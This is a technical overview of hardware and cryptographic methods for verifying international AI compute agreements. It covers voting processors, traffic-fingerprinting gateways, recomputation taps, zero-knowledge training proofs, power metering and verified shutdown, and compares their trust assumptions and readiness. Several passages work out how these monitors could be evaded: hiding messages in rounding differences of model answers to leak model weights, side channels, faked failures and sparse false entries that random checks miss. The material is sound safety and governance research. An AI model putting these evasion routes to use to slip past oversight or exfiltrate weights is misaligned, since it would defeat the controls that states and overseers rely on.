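- An undated entry in a directory run by Protocol Labs, a technology company, comes from a team designing tamper-proof computing hardware that can enforce policies locally. The team reports showing prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues and raising philanthropic seed funding.
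- The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. jonathan h, advertising jobs there, writes that the product prevents even nanometer-scale modifications to chips. This is the company's own claim.

In April 2026, Ansari classified on-chip metering of computation as still needing research, citing an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes. It is unclear whether anyone has since combined a guarantee processor, an interlock and a tamper-responsive enclosure in one working device.

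### Processors that vote

To guard against a factory that departs from the published design, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same program on all of them, and accepting the result that at least two produce. Engineers already use a similar technique to protect safety-critical systems against faulty chips.

Suppose that each processor has a probability p = 0.05 of giving a false result because an attacker controls it, and that the three fail independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail or if all three do:

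3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0071 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.007

Voting would thus make a false result about seven times less likely than with a single processor. Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.02 that all three share a flaw that defeats them together. The total becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 0.027

Almost three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding two more processors would help very little. The chance that a majority of the five would fail independently is only about 0.001, but the total risk would still be about 0.021.

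A shared flaw could come from the program that all the processors run, from a tool used to design them or from a common supplier. If three companies manufacture the same open design, experts need to audit it only once, but any mistake they miss will be in all three chips. The processors also share their inputs, so a falsified power sensor that feeds all three will make them produce the same wrong answer. The component that counts the votes is another single point of failure, although it can be simple enough to formally prove correct.

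If all three processors had to approve before the accelerator could run, a false approval would require three independent failures, which has a probability of about 0.01%. But any one processor could then block the accelerator, and there is about a 14% chance that an attacker controls at least one. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several manufacturers may increase this risk of sabotage. Voting also doesn't protect secrecy, because each processor sees the data and could leak it.

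Ansari instead describes dividing the trust among up to 10,000 small security blocks on a single chip. Each block independently checks the operator's license and can switch off part of the chip's essential logic. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would account for about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks would be spread across the chip with no single boundary protecting them. They would also presumably share the same design, and therefore the same flaws.

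### Fingerprinting all traffic

Two rival states cannot form a majority if each trusts only its own processor. Cankaya and colleagues get around this with a gateway in which neither side has to trust the other's devices, because each side can check what the other's devices send out. The gateway sits on the links between a data center and the outside world and works as follows:

1. The operator's device and the verifier's device each choose a random number and commit to it before revealing it. They combine the two numbers, so neither side controls the result.
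2. A device called an active warden removes places where the operator could hide a message. It replaces arbitrary values in the packet headers, such as port numbers, with the shared random numbers and sets unused bytes to zero. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
3. Another device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
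4. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber without any processor, give each side a copy of the relevant signals. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. The verifier confirms that the warden used the agreed numbers.

The operator keeps the original data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which examines it without showing it to the verifier.

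Each side still has to trust its own devices, and both have to trust the hash function, the splitters and the physical surveillance that prevents traffic from bypassing the gateway. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that such taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. An operator might otherwise send data out by radio or through the power lines.

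The gateway does not observe what happens inside the data center, so it would not directly detect a secret training run. Its purpose is to stop the operator from getting the results out. Cankaya and colleagues also place no limit on hidden messages coming in, because customers' requests can contain almost anything.

Some hidden messages could still get out, most seriously through the answers that AI models give to customers. Two correct runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding, so a checker has to accept small differences. An operator can use those differences to encode about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, with every GPU fully busy and the operator controlling every answer, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

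An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode information in the point where each answer breaks off, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. Nobody had built one when they published the design in April 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. They point out that other researchers have built wardens that run at the higher speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

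### Taps with later recomputation

A hash can prove that the operator has not changed a file since the gateway recorded it, but checking how the file was produced requires repeating the calculation. The verifier picks some recorded answers at random, and the operator supplies the original requests, the model and its settings. A separate facility then runs the requests again. If a recorded answer came from an undeclared model, it should not match the new one.

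Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a share p of the answers is false and every check on a false answer exposes it, the chance of finding nothing in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the answers are false, no matter how many the data center produced. This works only if the operator cannot predict which answers the verifier will choose, so the verifier must receive the hashes before the operator learns the selection.

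Repeating the calculation exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya and colleagues would require the operator to log whatever affects the order, such as how the system grouped requests. Many of the fastest inference programs can already give identical results on identical hardware with identical settings. Removing the rounding differences would also eliminate most of the 40-million-bit leak.

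The facility could even use accelerators that the verifier doesn't trust, if taps control what goes in and out of them. An accelerator that never receives the operator's answer can't copy it, so it has to do the calculation. The verifier then needs to trust only the much simpler device that compares the two answers.

Recomputation still requires a facility that the verifier trusts to report honestly and the operator trusts with its models and customers' data. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of this facility out of their proposal, although it may be the harder part of the problem. The operator also has to store everything the gateway hashes for as long as it wants to be able to prove compliance. Cankaya and colleagues expect this storage to cost very little compared with the data center.

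Training is harder to check this way than inference, because most of its traffic stays inside the data center. The verifier would need extra taps between the servers, where much more data flows. Petrie and Aarne describe another method, which is to take snapshots of the accelerators' memory at random times and store their hashes in protected hardware. At an audit, the developer hands over the snapshots, code and data, and shows how each snapshot led to the next. This gives good evidence about training but reveals almost everything to the auditor.

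### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could do the checking on its own machines and give the verifier only the proof. The main obstacle has been the extra computation, which one earlier estimate put at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the developer's overhead could be only 2–10%. Most of the reduction comes from proving small random samples of the training and running the calculations on ordinary GPUs.

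The method uses Merkle roots. A Merkle root is a single hash that summarizes a large collection of data so that anyone can later check one item against the hash without seeing the other items.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's architecture, the training data and the initial weights: commitment = H(H(architecture), root of data, root of initial weights).
2. During training, the GPUs calculate roots for six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and the developer publishes them. Network taps separately hash the messages between servers.
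3. The auditor chooses a step and some random entries in its results. The developer runs the step again and gives the numbers privately to a public checking program. The program proves that the numbers match the published roots and that the arithmetic is right.

If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But the same number of checks will miss every error 63% of the time if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, so the protection they give depends on how much harm an operator can do with very few false entries.

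The proofs can also include a running total of the computation used. Each step adds to the total, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds a limit declared in advance. Regulators who set compute thresholds currently have to rely on what developers report.

The mathematical checks still depend on trusted hardware, because without the network taps a developer could use the GPUs for something else while publishing a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer taps that the auditor owns, but would accept network cards with signed firmware at first, which would put the card manufacturer's key back in the TCB. The verifier also has to trust the cryptography and the checking program, which anyone can inspect.

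The taps do not capture NVLink traffic inside a server. The proposal covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier.

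The 2–10% estimate is for a 405-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $2 million to $10 million more. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, which the paper estimates from measurements with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The estimate also assumes a particular way of dividing the model among GPUs. With tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications between GPUs, today's repeatable settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%.

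Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, and they list thirteen problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the model's weights. They write that nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million parameters. They also cite a system that proved fine-tuning steps for a 13-billion-parameter model, so they presumably mean proving the exact arithmetic that GPUs use, which that system only approximated. A frontier model is several hundred thousand times larger than a million-parameter model, so the "possible" in the paper's title is best read as a research hypothesis.

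### Measuring power from outside

A power meter on the supply line needs far less trusted code than any of these designs. The verifier must trust the meter and its wiring, and must know about every other power source, including on-site generators and batteries. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without physical changes, and suggest using them to cross-check other evidence.

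Measuring power is most useful for setting an upper limit on how many chips a site can run at full power. A B200 uses up to 1,200 W, so a site that draws 1 MW can run at most about 830 of them this way, even with nothing left for cooling. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. The meter reading would therefore be good evidence that a small site was not training such a model at normal speed.

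A power meter is much less informative at a large data center with many customers. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of power-based training detection, and Kimpson's test on a single GPU is too small to establish it. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for finding large sites, but says that identifying AI training will require further engineering and other signals. The equipment should add little cost, since data centers already meter their power.

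### Verified shutdown

Barnett describes a last resort for states that trust none of these methods, which is to power down or physically disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The inspectors can do this without a classifier, a signing key or access to a model, but they need meters, an accurate count of the chips and some way to make sure that nobody turns the chips back on after the inspectors leave, such as seals, cameras or permanent staff.

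Shutdown is technically ready now, but the operator loses all the income the chips could have earned, including from running existing models. A partial shutdown would cost less. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or more GPUs to train can run on only a few, so a state could switch off most of its chips and still use the models it already has. That would be enough if the agreement restricted only new training, but not if an existing model were itself dangerous, because a malicious actor would need only a few GPUs to run it.

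Inspectors also cannot turn off chips they don't know about. Every method in the table has the same limit, because each one monitors only the hardware or sites where it is installed.

| Approach | What the verifier still has to trust | What it cannot see at a monitored site | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG with interlock | Guarantee processor, enclosure, supply chain, whoever approves updates | Work inside the accelerator that the processor does not sample | $10–100 million to develop a retrofit; unknown slowdown | Two to four years for an easy retrofit; 3.7–7.9 years for built-in hardware to displace older chips |
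| Three voting processors | Any two of the three, shared code and inputs, the vote counter | The same as a single processor | Three processors in place of one | Proposal; similar methods exist in safety engineering |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Its own devices, the splitters, surveillance of the site | Calculations whose results stay inside; small leaks | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration | Design and software simulation |
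| Taps with recomputation | All of the above row, plus the checking facility | Training, unless there are also taps between servers | Storage of all recorded traffic, and computing time for checks | Components exist; exact repetition is still difficult at scale |
| External power measurement | Meter, wiring, knowledge of all power sources | What the chips are calculating | Low | Ready for rough limits |
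| Zero-knowledge proofs | Network taps, cryptography, checking program | Traffic inside a server; several common kinds of training | Estimated 2–10% of the training cost | About three years, if thirteen open problems are solved |
| Verified shutdown | Inspectors, meters, seals, chip inventory | Nothing that matters while the power is off | All use of the chips | Ready |
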